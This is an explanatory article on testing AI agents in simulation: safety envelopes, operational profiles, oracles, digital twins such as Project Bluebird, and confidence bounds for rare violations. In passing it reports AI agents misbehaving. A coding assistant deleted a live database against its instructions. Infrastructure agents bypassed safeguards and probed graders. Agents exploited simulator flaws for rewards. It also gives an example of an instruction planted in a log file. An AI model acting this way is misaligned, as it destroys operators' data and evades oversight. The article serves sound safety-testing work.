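# Testing AI agents in simulation: what it can show about safety, and with what confidence

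## What does it mean to verify an AI agent in simulation?

Simulation-based verification means running an AI agent many times in an artificial environment before its release, to check that it stays within stated safety and security limits. Developers test self-driving cars and robots this way, as well as software agents, which use language models (the systems behind chatbots) to operate computers on someone's behalf.

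An AI agent takes actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment under little or no human oversight. The environment can be physical, like a road, or virtual, like a file system, and the definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* covers both. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an agent by its states, which change when the agent acts and also when something happens outside its control. For example, a self-driving car's state changes when it brakes and when a van pulls out in front of it.

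An agent built on a language model can behave differently from one occasion to the next because of the model itself, as well as because of outside events. A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and it normally picks each token by a weighted random draw. Developers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token, but as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, the answers still vary. This happens because providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers, which changes the rounding. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a user can send the same text twice and get two different answers for this reason alone.

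Small differences between runs may not matter much in a chatbot, but they grow in an agent because it builds each step on the one before. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that they diverged within the first 1% of their length. Even at temperature zero, some attempts went on to use different strategies and reach opposite outcomes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on each task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. They found that agents able to solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, so developers have to think in terms of probabilities.

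### Why developers use a simulator

The most obvious reason to test an agent in simulation is that its mistakes could do harm in the real world. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. A developer would rather discover such a tendency on a copy of the database.

Simulation also makes testing cheaper and faster. Few companies will break their own web shop to see whether an agent can repair it, so Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built test shops for *Incident-Arena*. They ran real business software on throwaway groups of machines, planted a fault, kept artificial customer traffic flowing, and gave agents up to an hour to repair the fault. Their 3,000 trials could take four months if run one after another, but copies of a simulated system can run side by side. Testers can also produce in an afternoon a fault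 that occurs once a year in a real system.

A simulator also lets the tester repeat a situation exactly. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays recorded snapshots of 754 cloud-computing failures, so every agent investigates the same evidence. *SREGym* (2026) argues that snapshots leave out the noise and changing conditions that make up much of the real job, so it tests agents on live systems. How much realism a test needs depends on what the developer wants to conclude from it. Some simulators, called digital twins, go as far as modeling one particular real system and taking in new data from it.

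### The safety envelope

Before testing, someone has to define acceptable behaviour precisely enough for a program to check it. The safety envelope is the set of states and actions the agent must stay within.

For automated vehicles, an envelope might require a gap of at least 30 metres to the vehicle ahead on a motorway. The simulator records both vehicles' positions many times a second, and a program calculates the gap from them. For a software agent, an envelope might forbid deleting data without a backup. The state then has to include a record of which backups exist, because the safety of a delete command depends on whether the data is backed up.

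A few more terms make the idea exact. A scenario is the starting conditions and outside events of one test: which server has failed, how many customers are online, what goes wrong ten minutes later. A run is one execution of the agent in one scenario, and because agents vary, the same scenario can produce many different runs. Written out, a run is a sequence of states and actions,

s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ

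and it contains a violation if any state or action in the sequence lies outside the envelope. One bad step is enough, however many good ones surround it. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, apply the same every-step rule to agents in banking and insurance. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a suspicious payment and file a report, it may not approve a loan, and it must verify a customer's identity before it touches an account.

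Now take an invented agent that maintains a company's cloud servers, the rented machines on which the company's software runs. Its safety envelope has three rules:

1. It deletes no data unless a complete backup exists.
2. It changes only the servers that the task names.
3. It widens nobody's access rights, its own included.

An agent that does nothing commits no violations but also fixes nothing. Fu and colleagues therefore give each repair two grades, one for whether the service recovered and one for whether the repair lasted, stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. An agent can also fix the fault by a forbidden shortcut. A violation does not always cause harm; for example, deleting data without a backup is a violation even if nobody ever needs the data.

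The same three rules can serve as a safety requirement or a security requirement. A safety requirement means the agent must not break the rules during ordinary work, even when ordinary mishaps occur. A security requirement also covers deliberate attempts to make the agent break them, such as planting a sentence in a log file that tells it to delete the old backups. Engineers can estimate how often ordinary mishaps occur, but an attacker looks for the one situation in which the agent fails and produces it on purpose. A good average over ordinary situations is therefore weak evidence that the agent is secure.

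### The violation probability

For accidents, the quantity of interest is the violation probability, p: the chance that the agent's next run in real use contains a violation. It is an average, and the weights in the average come from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations that the agent meets in use. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x, and v(x) is the probability that a run in that scenario contains a violation, then

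p = Σ P(x) · v(x), summed over all scenarios x.

For conventional software that always responds to the same situation in the same way, v(x) is either 0 or 1, and the formula becomes the one that *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes from safety-critical systems engineering. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same form for neural networks. To estimate p, a tester draws scenarios according to the profile, scores each run 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and takes the mean. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues) estimates the probabilities of events in an agent's runs this way.

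The weights matter a great deal. Suppose two companies use the identical cloud agent, with these invented figures:

| Kind of task | Share at company A | Share at company B | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting servers | 90% | 81% | 0 |
| Changing settings | 9% | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Moving stored data | 1% | 10% | 1 in 50 |

The same agent has a p of 0.00029 at company A, or about one violation in 3,400 tasks, and 0.00209 at company B, or about one in 480. Zhao gives a real example from an evaluation of the language model GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

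Testers can't list every scenario, so they group them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sorts tasks into classes by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task, and estimates the share of each class from a log of past use. When the tests contain the classes in the wrong proportions, testers can re-weight the results to match the profile, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does. The profile is still uncertain, particularly for a new product with no log. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when no single one is defensible.

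A large collection of hard test cases can be useful for finding faults, but it does not yield p. Zhao illustrates the difference with an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

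The agent's version has to be fixed too, including its model, written instructions, tools, permissions and settings. Tuan and Sanyal trace two missed matches against a sanctions list at a Vietnamese bank to a misconfigured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that providers may also replace a model without changing its name. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore starts its test plan by identifying the agent and the versions of its components. *Incident-Arena* has 3,000 trials, but a violation rate pooled across them would not describe any single agent. The trials cover ten agent configurations at several levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each of 20 tasks, so each combination of configuration and effort level has only 60 runs.

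The oracle is the program, instrument or grader that decides whether a run contained a violation, and it can be wrong. *SREGym* reports that in ITBench, an earlier test of cloud agents, a script that only restarted software could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems, because the restart silenced the alarm while the defect remained. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service test, after other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. An oracle can also miss a violation, such as a deleted file, if the logs don't record it. *InfraBench* (2026) searched the logs of infrastructure agents for destructive file operations, bypassed safeguards and attempts to probe the grader. It listed 27 such actions in 16 trials, but warned that gaps in the logs limit comparisons between agents. Fu and colleagues fail any run whose evidence is missing or malformed,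 which seems the right default where safety is at stake.

Without a stated profile, version and oracle, then, "p is below one in a thousand" is not yet a claim that anyone could check.

### Testing, proof and the right question

Statistical testing can make a high violation probability implausible, but it cannot show that a violation is impossible. A formal proof can show this within limits. It establishes that no run of a mathematical model of the agent and its environment leaves the envelope, including runs that no tester would think to try.

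The size of neural networks is an obstacle to traditional verification. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that traditional methods already struggled with programs of several thousand lines, while modern neural networks have millions or billions of neurons. The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, still states that such techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. The environment is another obstacle. Gros and colleagues note that the older tools need it written in a special modelling language, but most simulators used in AI research are ordinary programs whose internal workings the tools cannot analyse. Statistical testing only requires running the simulator and observing what happens. Proof remains practical for small programs around the agent, such as a runtime monitor that blocks any delete command when no backup exists.

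Both methods serve verification, which means checking whether the agent meets the stated requirement. Validation means checking whether that was the right requirement and whether the simulator is the right model of the world. The Singapore Consensus describes verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

The cloud agent could pass verification and fail validation in either respect. Its first rule demands a complete backup, but a complete backup may be impossible to restore, in which case the company loses its data even though the agent obeyed the rule. Or the simulated storage service may finish a backup instantly when the real one takes ten minutes. An agent that orders a backup and deletes the original a second later would then never break the rule in the simulator, but would destroy data once deployed. More runs in the same simulator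 would not reveal either problem.

### Three thousand tasks without a violation

Suppose the developer has frozen the cloud agent's version and drawn the scenarios from a year of the company's maintenance requests, in their real proportions. One run covers one request from start to finish. After each run, a program reads the storage, server and access logs to check whether the agent broke any of the three rules. The agent has completed 3,000 simulated tasks, and the program has found no violation.

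The observed violation rate is zero, but the true rate, p, may be higher. An agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 tasks on average would still show no violations in the same test about three times in four. The developer can therefore claim only an upper confidence bound on p, which is the highest value that the results do not rule out at a chosen level of confidence.

The figure may not hold over long use. A busy company might give the agent 3,000 tasks in a month, and a small risk per task adds up over years. Work in production is also continuous. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) observes that tests of cloud agents typically start from a clean system, introduce one fault and stop when the agent submits an answer, whereas real faults overlap and each repair changes the system for the next one.

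The results may not hold outside the simulator. All 3,000 runs took place in a simulation the developer built, with imitated traffic and storage and only the faults that someone had anticipated. The company's servers may differ from the simulation in ways the developer never noticed, and the agent may behave differently on them.

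## How is a simulated test campaign built?

A test campaign turns a safety requirement into a count of runs and violations. The developer writes the requirement as a rule that a program can check, chooses scenarios, builds an environment, freezes the agent's version and runs many copies at once. The program that checks the rule, called the oracle, then judges the stored record of each run. A choice at any of these steps can change what the final count means.

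### From a requirement to a verdict

The cloud agent's first rule, that it deletes no data unless a complete backup exists, still leaves a programmer with questions. Does overwriting a file count as deleting it? Is last week's backup complete if the data changed yesterday? A stricter version says that whenever the agent deletes or overwrites a data set d, the storage log must already show a finished backup that is newer than the last change to d. Logicians write such a rule with □ for "always" and ⇒ for "implies":

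□ (delete(d) ⇒ current_backup(d))

Tuan and Sanyal use the same notation for an American rule against money laundering:

□ (amount > $10,000 ⇒ ◇ file_report)

Here ◇ means "eventually". No finite test can show that an agent has broken this requirement, because the agent might still file the report after the test ends. A tester therefore has to replace "eventually" with a deadline.

The developer then writes scenarios, drawing some from the operational profile. To look for faults, the developer can also derive scenarios from the rules. Tuan and Sanyal's procedure starts from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, regulations and business measures. For each regulation, it produces at least one case where the agent should apply the regulation and one where it should detect a breach. If the regulation contains a number, the procedure adds cases just above and just below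 it. It also produces attacks on every action the agent may take. For the cloud agent, a useful pair of cases would be a backup that finishes one second before the delete command and one that finishes a second after.

To test the idea, they had a language model write 1,800 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and compared the scenarios with a checklist of 125 legal requirements. Scenarios written with the ontology covered 48.3% of the checklist, while those written from a grid of invented personas and situations, a common commercial method, covered 33.1%. When the model received only the agent's role and industry, its scenarios covered about 41%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the ontology. Even the best method left more than half the requirements untested, although the framework requires 95% coverage before an agent can be certified. The ontology's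 true coverage may be even lower, since the same person designed the ontology and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

A hundred rented cloud machines can finish 3,000 half-hour tasks in 15 hours, but the runs must not share anything that an agent can change. If two runs use the same storage, one agent can delete a file that the other needs, and the two results are then no longer independent evidence.

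The program that manages the runs also needs a time limit for each run. Tuan and Sanyal propose a program that runs ten scenarios at once and stops each after 60 seconds by default. If an agent would have deleted the wrong data in the second minute, the run ends before the agent breaks a rule, so the program should record that run as unfinished rather than as a pass.

The developer freezes the agent's version before the runs that count. To enforce this, Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate with a cryptographic signature tied to the agent's code, the model version and the ontology version, so changing any of them invalidates the certificate. If the developer rewrites an instruction after run 1,400, the count of runs restarts at zero.

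Each run should leave a trace, a full record of the states, the agent's actions and the responses it received. Replaying the trace shows exactly what happened, whereas running the scenario again may not. Stored traces also let a tester apply a repaired oracle to old runs without running the agent again.

An ordinary program can serve as the oracle when the rule concerns a distance or a log entry. For rules about what an agent tells a customer, testers often use a second language model as a judge. Tuan and Sanyal's judge gives each response a pass or fail, a score and a reason. Their framework approves an agent that passes 95% of scenarios, a threshold they call illustrative. That threshold would be far too lax for a safety envelope, because the cloud agent could break a rule in 150 of its 3,000 tasks and still be approved.

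### How much of the real system to include

The environment can contain more or less of the real system. Engineers say a component is "in the loop" when it receives the agent's actions and sends responses back to the agent.

| Step | What is real | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pure software | The agent | Many fast, cheap and repeatable runs |
| Real software, virtual devices | The agent and the programs it works with | Bugs, settings and incompatibilities in those programs |
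| Hardware in the loop | The agent, the programs and some physical equipment | Real timing, sensor noise, delays and wear |

The simplest level of testing has a driving agent steer a car modeled entirely with equations. The next level passes the agent's commands through the car's actual braking software but still simulates the brakes. Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the real brake computer, which sits on a bench and receives artificial sensor signals.

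For the cloud agent, the pure software step could use a program that imitates a storage service's replies. The middle step uses the real database and backup software on throwaway machines, as *Incident-Arena* does with its web shops. The top step uses physical servers like the company's own, with disks that fill up and fail. A test with real backup software would show that a backup takes ten minutes, but only if the test database is about as large as the company's, because a tiny copy would finish in a second.

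Adding physical hardware makes a simulation more realistic but slower, because a part such as a brake cannot run faster than real time, as software can. Developers can therefore do most runs in software and repeat a sample on hardware to see whether the results agree. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists friction, air resistance, changing light and sensor delays among the details that simulators leave out, and adds that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real operation. UN rules call for manufacturers of automated vehicles to show that their simulation tools are credible.

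### Digital twins

A digital twin models one real system and is updated with data from it, whereas even a very detailed simulator may represent no particular system. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, trace the idea to NASA's Apollo programme, where engineers wanted simulators that would track a spacecraft's health from incoming data. Their modern example is a model of one jet engine in service, updated with live sensor readings to estimate the engine's remaining life. Two initially identical engines would have different twins after a year of different flights.

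Zech and David reserve the term "digital twin" for a two-way connection, in which the virtual side can also control the physical one. They call it a digital shadow if data flows automatically only from the real system to the virtual one, and a digital model if people transfer the data by hand. Many writers use "digital twin" more loosely. For testing, the useful part is the data from the real system, which keeps the test environment up to date. Someone testing a cloud agent might copy the company's current server list, software versions and access rights every night, but would not want the test to change the real servers.

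If continual updates change the twin halfway through the campaign, the early and late runs take place in different environments. The developer should freeze a snapshot of the twin along with the agent, then repeat some tests when the twin has changed.

### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe the digital twin they built for the project to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft in the upper airspace between airports. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including flight plans, weather, controllers' instructions and radar positions about every six seconds. A live feed can supply current traffic. Because the twin sends nothing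 back to the aircraft, Zech and David would call it a digital shadow.

Controllers divide this airspace into 32 sectors, and the tester assigns one or more of them to the agent. Everywhere else, the twin replays aircraft as they really flew. The traffic that reaches the agent is therefore realistic, but the replayed aircraft keep to their recorded tracks whatever the agent does. Testers who want the next sector to react to the agent can put a human in charge of it. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, a simulator takes over its movement. The agent gives the instructions that a human controller would, such as to turn, climb or contact the next sector. A small program plays the pilot. It responds after a delay and can be set to misunderstand instructions. The agent sees the weather forecast but not the "true" wind that moves the simulated aircraft.

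Two aircraft of the same type can respond differently to the same instruction, because they differ in weight, pilot and procedures, which the controller cannot see. The standard industry model, called BADA, calculates a climb or descent from thrust, drag, speed and mass, but gives a single path each time. Bluebird keeps the physics and randomises some of the inputs. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, give the drag on a descending aircraft at altitude h as

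D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ(h) is the average drag curve, and each φ is a typical deviation from that average. For each flight, the simulator draws the weights α at random from a distribution fitted to past flights of that aircraft type. It varies airspeed the same way, and in a climb it varies thrust instead of drag. The physics equations keep the resulting path plausible.

This randomness matters for both training and testing. An agent trained on fixed paths may learn those exact paths and do poorly with real traffic. A test with only average climbs would miss an unusually slow climb that brings two aircraft too close together.

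A program can easily check the central safety rule, which is that aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A second measure, "technical safety", tests whether the aircraft would stay separated if the agent gave no further instructions, with wide margins for uncertainty. This catches an agent that keeps the minimum distance only by luck. The twin runs up to 200 times faster than real time, so these checks can cover a lot of traffic. Pepper and colleagues argue that automated checks still miss the situational judgement of trained controllers, so qualified controllers also watch the agents work and grade them.

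To judge whether the twin is accurate enough, Keane and colleagues compare the cleaned data with the real world, then the replayed flights with the cleaned data, and then the simulated flights with the replay. The last part of their argument covers the connection to the agents and how to assess them. Checking one stage at a time helps to locate errors. For example, the records sometimes label an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. Better physics would not fix this, so the team uses radar data to measure how long pilots waited and corrects the label.

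For descending Boeing 737-800s, they compared the descent times of simulated flights with those of real flights held out of training. The average shift needed to turn one set of times into the other was 31.8 seconds. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.158, which means that at some duration the share of completed descents differed by about 16 percentage points.

It is unclear whether this is good enough, because Keane and colleagues set no threshold for failure. They start by checking whether the distributions look similar and whether a new version improves on the old one. Without a threshold tied to what the agent has to do, the numbers can help improve the twin but cannot show whether it is good enough. Keane and colleagues state that they do not yet claim to have assured the twin. They also leave open whether anyone can assure a twin separately from the agents that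 use it, since the combination may behave in ways that neither part does alone.

NATS (2026) reports that the technology nonetheless helped to assess trainee controllers in autumn 2025. The next step for the agents is a shadow trial, in which an agent handles live traffic data but no pilot receives its instructions. Aerospace America described plans to give an agent live data in a 2026 experiment.

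### How much attention the simulation gap receives

Bluebird's detailed accounting seems to be unusual. In *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, Liu and David (2025) surveyed 22 studies published up to June 2024 and found "little attention" to the simulation gap. Nine of the studies had no procedure for updating the simulator, including seven of the 19 that described full, two-way digital twins. The studies also described their simulation methods poorly, earning under half the available marks on that question, and none published the data needed to reproduce their results.

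Most of these projects used twins to train agents or to generate training data, so the survey is weaker evidence about dedicated safety testing. Its sample is also small and ends in mid-2024. Still, the survey is a good reason not to accept the label "digital twin" as evidence of accuracy. Liu and David note that ISO 23247, the international standard for digital twins in manufacturing, does not cover verification, validation or uncertainty either.

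### The equivalent for software agents

A software agent's environment is itself software, so a tester can copy much of it exactly, usually with containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs and keeps it separate from other programs, and a tester can create or discard one within seconds. The tester loads a copy of the company's database, with personal details replaced, and restores it to its original state before every run.

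People are harder to copy, so testers use a language model to play them. Stiefel discusses this method with Zhou Yu in *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*. What an agent does next in a conversation depends on earlier replies, and a simulated user with a persona and a goal can respond to each turn in a way that a fixed list of questions and reference answers cannot. Tuan and Sanyal describe a commercial product from Lyzr that combines personas with situations to produce more than 20,000 simulations. For the cloud agent, the simulated user might be a hurried employee who asks it to "clean up the old files" and gets annoyed when it asks which ones.

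A language model can also imitate the agent's tools. In ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, a model read each command that the agent issued and wrote a plausible response, so nobody had to build the tool. OpenAI has since developed its own tool simulator. The method is attractive for services that are expensive or dangerous to copy, but it can make safety tests less reliable. If a language model imitates the backup service and reports a finished backup, no backup exists, and the oracle can check the agent only against the model's output. If that output no longer reflects a failed backup twenty steps later, the oracle may miss a violation or report one that did not occur.

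It therefore makes sense to use real software for anything named in the safety envelope and to imitate the rest. The cloud agent's tester would run the actual storage, backup and access-control programs in containers, and could use a language model to imitate the company's billing service.

### Misleading results before any statistics

Testers tend to include the scenarios that are easy to simulate, which can skew a campaign's results before anyone calculates a confidence level. In the earlier example of two companies, moving stored data made up 10% of the work at company B and caused nearly all of the violations. It is also the hardest kind of task to simulate, because it needs large volumes of realistic data. If the tester leaves it out, the violation probability appears to be about one in 10,000 when it is actually one in 480, and adding more runs will not correct the error.

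Keane and colleagues list omissions of this kind in Bluebird. The twin cannot yet represent holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait. It treats an instruction to fly at "greater than" some speed as meaning exactly that speed. The team also filters emergency, military and police flights out of its data. Such exclusions are reasonable if the final claim is limited in the same way. Testers should also record scenarios that crash the simulator, because they may be the complicated ones.

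Generated scenarios can fill some of the gaps, but they need checking. Bluebird uses language models to write traffic scenarios, and GPT-5, when told of its errors, met every benchmark for matching the requested number of aircraft, routes and crossings. Keane and colleagues point out that a request may still describe traffic that never occurs, so they plan to compare the generated traffic with real traffic from days or sectors held back for this purpose.

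Even when the logs are complete, the oracle can miss violations. A program that searches the cloud agent's logs for delete commands will miss a file the agent destroyed by overwriting it. Suppose the agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks on average. With a perfect oracle, 3,000 tasks would produce a clean report about 5% of the time. If the oracle misses half of the violations, this rises to 22%.

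Testers can measure the problem by planting faults. Tuan and Sanyal put 25 faults into agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold, and ran their generated tests on those agents. The tests caught between 40% and 57% of the faults, depending on how the main model had written the scenarios. The ontology-based scenarios, which had covered the most regulations, caught the fewest, although they did better when other language models wrote them. Tests can miss a fault because no scenario triggers it or because the judge overlooks it, and a tester should find out which. For the cloud agent, the developer could build a version that deletes data without a backup and check that the oracle flags every case.

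Finally, the agent may have seen the test before. Keane and colleagues want to keep training and testing separate by holding back certain sectors or periods from training. For the simplified training airspace, they can follow the college for human controllers, which uses one set of exercises for practice and another for assessment. Developers can easily lose this separation by accident. Suppose the cloud agent breaks a rule in one scenario, the developer rewrites its instructions, and the agent then passes the same 3,000 scenarios. Because the developer has now used those scenarios to improve the agent, new ones are needed to test how it handles tasks it has not met.

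An agent trained and tested in the same simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's flaws and keep doing so in every new scenario, because the flaws are still there. One project in Liu and David's survey had people watch its agents during training to stop them from earning rewards through unintended flaws in the virtual environment. To expose this behavior in testing, the tester has to change the environment, for instance by repeating some of the runs with real software or hardware in the loop.

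## What does a series of tests without a failure prove?

Suppose the cloud agent's 3,000 simulated tasks match the company's real work, the agent has not seen any of them before, and the oracle catches every violation. The clean record then rules out high values of p, the probability that the agent's next run contains a violation. A short calculation gives the cutoff.

### The zero-failure bound

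Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so if p stays the same and the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that breaks a rule once in 100 tasks has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing 3,000 tasks cleanly. The agent mentioned earlier, which breaks a rule once in 10,000 tasks, has about a three-in-four chance.

Testers usually draw the line at 5%. The upper confidence bound is then the value of p that solves

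(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 the answer is 0.000998, or just under 0.1%. There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without breaking a rule, the statistical "rule of three" lets the developer claim, at 95% confidence, that the agent breaks a rule in at most about one task in 1,000. A company that gives the agent 3,000 tasks a month could therefore see three violations every month even if the claim is true.

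A stricter claim needs proportionally more runs. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. If each run takes half an hour, a hundred machines would need six days for the 30,000 runs and 20 months for the 3 million. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Runs that share a cause of failure provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

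### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes the method. If testers applied it to many agents, the bound would be at or above the true p at least 95% of the time. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%.

The probability that p is below 0.1% after 3,000 clean tasks depends on how likely that was before the test, so it need not be 95%. Suppose a company tests 1,000 different agents, of which 50 never break a rule and 950 break one in every 800 tasks on average. Each of the 950 bad agents has a 2.3% chance of completing 3,000 tasks cleanly, so about 22 of them pass, along with all 50 good ones. The bound is therefore wrong for only about 22 of the 1,000 agents, which is within the 5% error rate that 95% confidence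 allows. But the company will only deploy agents that passed, and about three in ten of those break rules more often than the bound. If most of the 1,000 agents had been good, nearly all of those that passed would have met the bound.

Kalra and Paddock add in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that statisticians speak of confidence rather than probability because, once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the stated range or doesn't. They note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. The cloud agent's 3,000 runs would give a bound of 0.023% at that level and 0.15% at 99%, so a bound is uninformative without its confidence level.

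The confidence level accounts only for random sampling error. The calculation gives the same 95% even if the simulator is unrealistic or the scenarios come from the wrong operational profile.

### When violations occur

If k of the n runs contain a violation, the tester looks for the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

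C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs contain a violation. When k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound. The solution is the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934. People call the interval "exact" because it uses the true probability of each count instead of a bell-curve approximation.

| Violations in 3,000 runs | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Total runs needed to claim 0.1% with that many violations |
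|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 6,290 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 7,750 |

Many programs instead report a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For zero violations in 3,000 runs, the upper end of that interval is 0.12%, so a test report should state which kind of interval it uses.

The normal interval, a popular method based on the bell curve, is unreliable when violations are rare. It takes the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. With no observed violations, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that violations never happen. Gros and colleagues reported such a result for an agent that crosses a grid of moving obstacles, giving a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. They call Clopper-Pearson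 intervals "sound" because these reach the promised confidence for every possible p. In their experiments, these intervals needed about twice as many runs. They favour sound methods for safety-critical uses, but their tool, PyDSMC, uses the standard methods by default, so a safety tester has to change the setting.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

PyDSMC uses statistical model checking, in which a program scores random runs, averages the scores and gives a statistical guarantee for the result. The tester can either choose the number of runs and accept the resulting precision, or choose the precision and calculate the number of runs needed before starting.

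Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple way to do the latter. It states that the observed rate differs from the true p by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever p is. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²).

To estimate p to within 0.01, the tester needs 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs, so estimating p to within 0.001 would take about 1.84 million.

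Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs to estimate p to within one percentage point, while 3,000 clean runs gave a bound of 0.1%. The inequality requires more runs because it has to hold for any violation rate, including one near 50%, where results vary the most. The 0.1% bound is available only if no violation occurs, and a developer can't count on that. The agent at company A in the earlier example breaks a rule about once in 3,400 tasks, which is better than one in 1,000, yet it would complete 3,000 tasks without a violation only about 42% of the time.

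An error of 0.01 is also far too wide for a safety envelope. With an estimated violation rate of 0.1%, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1%, or about one violation in 91 tasks. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for a success rate or an average score. For rare violations, testers do better with Clopper-Pearson intervals, or with methods such as importance sampling that make failures more frequent in the simulator and correct for this afterwards.

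### Stopping when the results look good

These formulas require the tester to choose the number of runs before seeing any results. The last column of the table shows why this is hard to do. A developer who wants to claim a violation rate below 0.1% and finds one violation in the first 3,000 runs could continue to 4,740, and then to 6,290 if a second violation turns up.

An agent whose true p is exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing at any one of these totals, if the total is chosen in advance. If the developer instead extends the test and stops at the first total where the agent passes, the chance rises to 7.6% with two totals to choose from and 10.8% with four. With no limit on extensions, the agent is certain to pass eventually.

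Starting over after each violation is worse. A developer might rewrite a line of the agent's instructions each time and restart the count from zero. If the rewrites make no difference, each attempt still has a 5% chance of producing 3,000 clean runs, so a clean set is more likely than not within 14 attempts. Restarting the count is right when the agent has changed, but the report should also state how many attempts came before the clean one.

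A sequential test lets the tester look at the results after every run and still keep the chance of wrongly passing the agent below 5%. The crude way to do this is to divide the 5% among a fixed number of looks. With four looks at 1.25% each, passing the agent at the first look takes about 4,380 clean runs instead of 3,000.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, needs fewer runs on average. The tester picks an unacceptable rate, say one violation in 1,000 tasks, and a good rate, say one in 10,000. A score starts at 1, and after each run the tester multiplies it by the probability of that result at the good rate divided by its probability at the unacceptable rate. A clean run multiplies the score by about 1.0009, and a violation multiplies it by 0.1. If the agent's true rate is one in 1,000 or worse, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at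 most one in 20, however often the tester checks it.

Without violations, the score reaches 20 after 3,327 runs, and each violation adds about 2,560 more. Being free to stop at any time therefore requires about 330 more runs than committing to 3,000 at the start. If the cloud agent's developer made that commitment, the 0.1% claim holds after 3,000 clean runs. If the developer planned to keep testing until the results looked good, the score at that point is only 14.9, and testing has to continue.

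Some widely used stopping rules give no such guarantee. Gros and colleagues point out that the Chow-Robbins method, which stops once a normal confidence interval is narrow enough, reaches its stated confidence only as the required width approaches zero. They offer EBStop as a sound alternative, which also checks after every run and uses the variation in the results so far to decide whether to stop. EBStop can require many runs, such as the 249,000 it needed to estimate the grid agent's average discounted score to within 2.5%.

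### Failure rates too low to test

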